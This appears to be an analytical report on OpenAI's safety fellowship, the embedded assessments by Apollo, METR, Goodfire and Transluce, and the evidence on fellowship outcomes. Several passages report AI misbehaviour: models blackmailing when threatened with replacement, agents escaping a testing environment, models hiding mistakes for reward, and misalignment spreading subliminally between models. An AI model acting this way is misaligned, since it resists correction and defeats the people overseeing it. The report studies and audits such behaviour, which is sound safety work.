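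Any fellow mentored by Korbak or Wang lost that mentor with about 18 weeks left. Carroll might have been a natural replacement for a project on monitoring agents. A change of mentor could still set the fellow back several weeks, since the new mentor would have to learn the project and might want to change it.

The firings may also affect fellows whose mentors kept their jobs. A cautious mentor may now be less willing to tell fellows about OpenAI's unpublished results, even when doing so could save a month of work.

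Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organizations. These rules would also help the fellowship. For example, they could let mentors discuss any failed experiment unless it involves an unreleased model or a current security weakness.

The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise about evaluators. Its authors feared the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

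### The four embedded assessments

On November 16, about five weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's inclusion meant that OpenAI hadn't ended their partnership. OpenAI called the assessments a first phase.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each organization gets what OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment.

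**Apollo Research** has the broadest task. It will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months, or about as much work as five fellows do in a full term. The team will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
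2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. People could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

To test the first claim, Apollo can look for training tasks in which a model earned more reward by hiding its mistakes.

METR plans two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access and sample checkpoints and records of the model's attempts at tasks. The second would follow METR's October test of OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents, but METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement on it in November.

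**Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's assessment could still make models safer, but it is less useful as an independent judgment of OpenAI.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The work lasts six weeks from early December, so it should end in mid-January, before the fellowship does. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and many records of earlier training and test runs, and can run some of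 their own tests.

### Pay, publication and disputes

Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI is covering only computing, equipment and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

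This record will help readers interpret a favorable report. If Transluce found no serious fault in OpenAI's deception tests but OpenAI had refused to give it half the test results, readers would know to give the finding less weight.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that a test missed 5% of deceptive answers from a released model and 40% from an internal one, the public would learn only the first figure. The board's Safety and Security Committee would get the complete findings.

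This restriction is serious because the Hugging Face agents escaped from OpenAI's own testing environment, and a model can do harm inside a lab long before the public can use it. Apollo's terms may allow more, since one of its two planned reports covers internal use.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something, such as that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment.

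The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumor. But it gives OpenAI some control over claims that have no written record. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces this control but doesn't remove it.

Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. This lets assessors bypass the managers whose work they are checking, although the committee is part of OpenAI's governance.

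### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The assessments fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence because Transluce negotiated the terms and had no obvious reason to understate its access.

NPR reported three main objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

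The example of the switched-off monitor illustrates the Slack objection. An assessor who requested the list of incidents from that weekend would find it empty and might conclude that the agents had behaved well. A message in a work channel could explain why the list was empty. OpenAI has fair reasons to be careful with Slack, which may contain personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety, but it could let assessors search only the channels of the teams they are assessing.

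OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a concern would therefore probably have to let OpenAI know about it. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR, which may discourage some employees from approaching Apollo.

Korbak thought OpenAI was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support his point about narrow assignments.

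OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for testing important safety claims.

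Her defense has some merit. Apollo probably needs training records more than it needs every Slack message, and an ordinary employee may never see the checkpoints that METR will examine. A narrow assignment also makes it easier to tell whether the assessors finished it. But assessors can follow up an unexpected problem only if they are allowed to look beyond the original question, and Transluce has to ask OpenAI for permission to do that.

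Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments and praised the choice of organizations, but judged that the assessments fell short of Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as meeting different promises, under what he calls the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's. He hoped the pilot would lead to the access Altman promised.

The assessments also fall short of GovAI's recommendations. Assessments of six weeks and four months are not continuous, and none of the four organizations appears to be focusing on security controls for internal agents, an obvious subject after agents escaped from a testing environment. Still, all four assessments go well beyond reviewing a company's own report.

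OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the terms. Those terms will be a better test of whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a first step. If they let Transluce publish findings about internal models and speak freely to staff, November's criticism will look premature.

### What fellows, assessors and employees can see and publish

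Neither Altman's promise nor the November agreements cover the fellows, who also may not benefit much from the assessors' findings during their term. Transluce's time at OpenAI ends about three weeks before the fellowship does, and Transluce must then send its report to OpenAI for review before publishing it. A fellow studying deception tests would probably have to finish the fellowship without seeing the report.

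The table compares the three groups as of December 2026. The assessors' column draws mainly on the terms for Apollo and Transluce, some of which don't apply to METR and Goodfire.

| | Fellow | Embedded assessor | OpenAI employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Yes, through the public API | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased models | No | Selected models | Depends on the job |
| Raw chain of thought from OpenAI's models | Not through the public API | Yes, at least for Transluce | Depends on the job |
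| Training and test records | Only what OpenAI publishes | Selected records | Depends on the job |
| Contact with staff | OpenAI mentors | Varies; Apollo can interview approved staff and must involve OpenAI before talking to others | Colleagues across the company |
| Internal Slack | No | No | Yes |
| Pay from OpenAI | Stipend | None for Transluce | Salary |
| Publication | Expected to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset; the public terms don't mention a review | Public reports after possible redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | Within limits set by OpenAI |
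| Use of staff remarks | No public rule | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Subject to OpenAI's confidentiality rules |
| Disputes | No public procedure | Transluce can go to executives, then the Safety and Security Committee | Managers and internal reporting channels |

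## What earlier fellowships produced and how to judge this one

OpenAI's first fellows still had nine of their 21 weeks left in early December 2026, so the best guide to what they might produce is the record of older programs. Most fellows in those programs go on to publish research or find work in AI safety. But the programs count these outcomes differently, and they often give a percentage without the number of people it is based on.

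### Papers, jobs and acceptance rates

The figures in the table come from the programs or from people promoting them. The Astra figure comes from bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, who gave it while advertising the program's latest round. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and its paper *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts later fellows' papers using the program's own records.

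| Program | Outcome | Out of how many | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 65% published work from the fellowship | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Over 80% produced papers | One earlier cohort, size not given | University of Chicago |
| Anthropic | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety | Past cohorts, total not given | Anthropic |
| Astra | 80% found full-time safety jobs | First cohort, size not given | bruce |
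| MATS | 78% were working on alignment | 72 alumni who answered the survey | MATS |
| MATS | 69% published at least once | 295 fellows, leaving out the newest cohort | MATS |

Anthropic's two publication rates can both be true. The lower rate covers everyone since 2025, probably including people who had only just finished, while the higher one covers a single cohort that Anthropic doesn't identify. If that was the first cohort, for which Anthropic planned 10 to 15 places, "over 80%" could mean as few as nine people.

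About 72 of the roughly 157 alumni of MATS's first four programs, or 46%, answered its survey. About 56 of them, or 78%, were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Alumni working on alignment were probably more likely to answer, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

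Publication counts also depend heavily on how long fellows have had to publish. In one older MATS group, 31 of 33 fellows had published at least once, compared with 12 of 87 in the newest cohort, who had had only about six months.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, asking how the program had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were a major part of the program's value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. An OpenAI fellow who works from home may therefore miss much of what MATS alumni valued.

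Acceptance rates at similar programs are low. cleverhack cites an estimate of 3% to 10% for selective full-time programs and about 1.6% for Anthropic, on more than 2,000 applications. That would be a little over 32 people, so the Anthropic figure probably describes a single round. MATS (2026) gives firmer numbers for its summer program, which offered places to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. OpenAI hasn't published how many applications it received or offers it made for its fellowship.

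### What fellows can do in a few months

Three of the projects Anthropic describes give an idea of the range of its fellows' work. They are among the best results from more than 200 people, so a typical fellow should expect something more modest.

The work on subliminal learning has a simple design:

1. A "teacher" model that loves owls writes sequences of numbers.
2. The researchers train a "student" model on those numbers.
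3. They ask the student about its preferences, and find that it has picked up the liking for owls.

The fellows found that misalignment can spread in the same way, even when the numbers are strictly filtered. The effect only occurs when teacher and student started as the same base model. The finding matters because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and someone checking that text for signs of bad behavior would find nothing. The experiment needs no secret data, but it involves retraining, so an OpenAI fellow would probably have to use open-weight models.

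Another group of fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send email and read sensitive information. Some learned that they were about to be replaced, or had goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from several labs then did harmful things, including blackmail. Such a study requires only API access, but staged situations can't show how often models behave like this in ordinary use.

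In a security project, fellows built AI agents to look for flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. The agents found flaws worth $4.6 million to an attacker, a dollar figure that outsiders can easily understand. Separately, they found two flaws that nobody had known about.

### Why success rates don't measure a program's effect

A fellowship that accepts one applicant in 20 picks people who were likely to do well anyway. To find out what the program added, we'd need to know how the same people would have done without it:

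effect = rate among fellows − rate the same people would have had without the fellowship

Two hypothetical programs have 20 fellows each. The selective one reports that 80% of its fellows found safety jobs, but 65% of the fellows would have found one anyway, so its effect is 15 percentage points, or three people. The other accepts beginners, and only 40% of them find safety jobs, but 10% would have found one anyway. Its effect is 30 points, or six people, which is twice the selective program's effect even though its success rate is half as high.

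The MATS records suggest that this problem is real. MATS tried to predict from fellows' applications alone which of them would publish afterward. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, its predictions ranked the one who published higher about three times in four. MATS tested the predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them, so the true accuracy is probably lower. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. Some fellows therefore published after MATS because they were already likely to publish when they applied.

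There's a similar pattern within MATS, which splits most cohorts into two groups. The second appears to consist of fellows who stayed for an extension. In each cohort from the fifth to the eighth, the second group published more often. In the eighth, 47 of 75 fellows in the second group had published, compared with 10 of 21 in the first. The extra months surely helped, but MATS extends people who have strong projects, so the counts alone can't separate the effect of more time from the effect of selection.

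Surveys can ask alumni what would have happened without the fellowship. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% of those who answered said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have existed without the program. These answers are guesses, and the figure includes people who said only "possibly". In the same survey, 30% said they would have come without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field.

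### Looking for a comparison group

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programs, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic's, and found that none had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. Clay had earlier collected the careers of more than 600 alumni in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, but left it to others to work out what the alumni would have done otherwise.

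She proposes comparing the last people a program admitted with the first people it turned down. Economists call a version of this a regression discontinuity design. If a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone above 80, an applicant with 81 and one with 79 are probably about equally able, and the main difference between them is that one got in. Any jump in later success at the cutoff is therefore a fair estimate of the program's effect. Programs already have the scores, and much of the other data needed is on public career pages, but programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the data this way.

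The method works best when selection is noisy near the cutoff, and selection does seem to be noisy there. MATS found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. That comparison includes only people who were admitted, which tends to make a test look less useful than it is, but it doesn't suggest that applicants just below the cutoff were much worse.

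*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied everyone who applied for a postdoctoral fellowship from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000, successful or not. Winning one led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%, which implies about five papers without the fellowship and six with it. If the institutes had reported only that their fellows averaged six papers, most readers would have given the fellowship far too much credit.

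An earlier version of the work, Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, suggests as an explanation that researchers who lose one grant often find another. The same could be true of AI safety, where people commonly apply to several fellowships at once. But the NIH funds people who already have doctorates and a research field. A five-month program for a physicist who has never run a safety experiment might have a larger effect, or almost none.

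Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety work faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. This is a reasonable aim if advanced AI is only a few years away, and it can be measured by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first job. Kidd also rejected choosing fellows by lottery, because good mentors are scarce volunteers who want to pick for themselves, but a study of past applicants wouldn't need a lottery.

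A commenter who had worked with another program, ML4Good, raised a better objection. They argued that a cohort's impact may come mostly from its best two or three people, whom a comparison at the cutoff doesn't cover. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data on this, and it affects the answer a lot.

The other difficulty is small numbers. Suppose a fellowship raises the share of people in safety jobs from 65% to 80%. With 30 fellows and 30 applicants who narrowly missed selection, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 points, so a study could easily miss the effect. The study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI couldn't do this alone with a cohort of ordinary size, but several programs could pool their records, and Constellation already works with three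 of them.

Even an exact count of the fellows who got jobs wouldn't show how much the field gained. If an equally good candidate would have taken the same job, the program has, as Thomas-Walters puts it, "moved a person around rather than adding one". She cites an estimate that research programs would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while the field was short of senior mentors. But a fellowship still saves employers some of the work of finding and testing candidates.

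### How a funder can affect research

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on whether research favors the company that pays for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier comparisons of drug and medical device studies. Industry-funded studies reported favorable results 27% more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34% more often. The usual signs of poor method didn't explain the gap. For example, a company can get a flattering result from a careful trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. A fellow could accidentally do the same by comparing an OpenAI safeguard only with an outdated one.

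The gap can be far wider when a finding threatens a company's whole business. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Funding also affects which questions researchers study. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly in health, and found that companies tend to favor research on things they can sell. A fellowship is more likely to have this problem than biased findings, because mentors from the company help choose the projects, which can skew the research without anyone altering a result.

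For AI, the evidence is mostly about how common industry funding is. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received some from large technology companies. They compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry but didn't measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions.

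The blackmail study, however, is a small piece of evidence that Anthropic will publish research that reflects badly on its own models. The company published the study and still advertises it, even though its models were among those that behaved badly. But its rivals' models behaved badly too, so the result was less awkward for Anthropic than if only its own had failed.

A fellowship's list of projects can show which topics it favors before anyone has results. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on December 2, 2026, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each by research theme. He calls each project a bet by the mentor who offers it. None of these four programs belongs to a lab, so they would make a useful baseline for OpenAI's fellowship if the company published its list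 of projects.

### Direct cost per paper

At the reported rates, each OpenAI fellow costs up to $152,850 in stipend and computing. The cost of a paper then depends on how many fellows publish and how many of them share each paper:

cost per paper = cost per fellow × fellows per paper / share of fellows who publish

The table is based on the publication rates Anthropic reports, because there are none for OpenAI yet, and on the assumption that no fellow is on more than one paper.

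| Computing used | Share who publish | Fellows per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1 | $101,000 |
| All of it | 80% | 1 | $191,000 |
| All of it | 65% | 1 | $235,000 |
| All of it | 65% | 2 | $470,000 |

A fair guess is that a paper with one fellow on it costs around $200,000. A paper that wouldn't exist without the program could cost much more. If 65 of every 100 fellows publish, but 45 would have published something similar anyway, the program adds only 20 papers, at about $764,000 each. The 45 is invented for this example, and nobody knows the real number.

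These sums leave out the time of OpenAI's mentors, the cost of choosing fellows, any benefits on top of the stipend, and the workspace. Mentoring a fellow for two hours a week would take 42 hours over the term. Constellation's yearly budget divided by the number of people who use its center each day is about $80,000, or $32,000 for 21 weeks, though much of that budget pays for other things. The sums also overstate the cost of API credits, which OpenAI can provide for less than their list price.

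Counting papers is also a crude way to judge a fellowship. One dataset that five labs use is worth more than several papers that nobody reads, and a fellow who publishes nothing may still have learned enough to do good work later. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programs and found that only one had published a full cost per outcome.

### Checks after February 5, 2027

OpenAI expects every fellow to finish a substantial piece of research, but counting papers on the last day would be too early. August 2027 would be a better date, with another count in early 2028 to include late papers. OpenAI would also need to say how many fellows it had, because ten papers would be excellent from 12 fellows but disappointing from 40. Anthropic's 65% is a reasonable standard for the program.

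**Findings unfavorable to OpenAI.** Nearly every safety paper reports that some model failed at something, so a few such findings would be weak evidence of the fellows' independence. Stronger evidence would be a fellow's paper showing that an OpenAI model did worse than its rivals on the same test, or that a claim in one of OpenAI's system cards was wrong. If a dozen fellows produced no such paper, that wouldn't prove much, since they may have worked on other questions. It also matters whether each paper discloses OpenAI's funding, the mentor's part in the work and any review before publication.

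One way to judge the fellowship is by whether others use its results. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on its more dangerous models. For OpenAI's fellows, comparable evidence would be a test that appears in a later system card, or a benchmark that another lab or a government institute runs on its own models. Citations are weaker evidence, because researchers cite plenty of work they never use.

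Thomas-Walters suggests looking at who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which for this cohort would be January 2028. Where they work will matter as well as how many there are. If OpenAI hires a third of the fellows, as Anthropic has done with its own, the program will have been a good recruiting tool, but the fellows' incentive to please the company will look stronger in hindsight. Comparing the fellows with applicants who just missed a place would be more useful, but only OpenAI and Constellation can do that.

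If OpenAI keeps to the same calendar, it will open applications for a second cohort around April 2027, before most of the first cohort's papers are out. A new round that early would show that the company was still willing to pay for the program, but little about the quality of the research. The new terms might be more informative, especially if they included the number of places and the rules on publication, which OpenAI left out in 2026.
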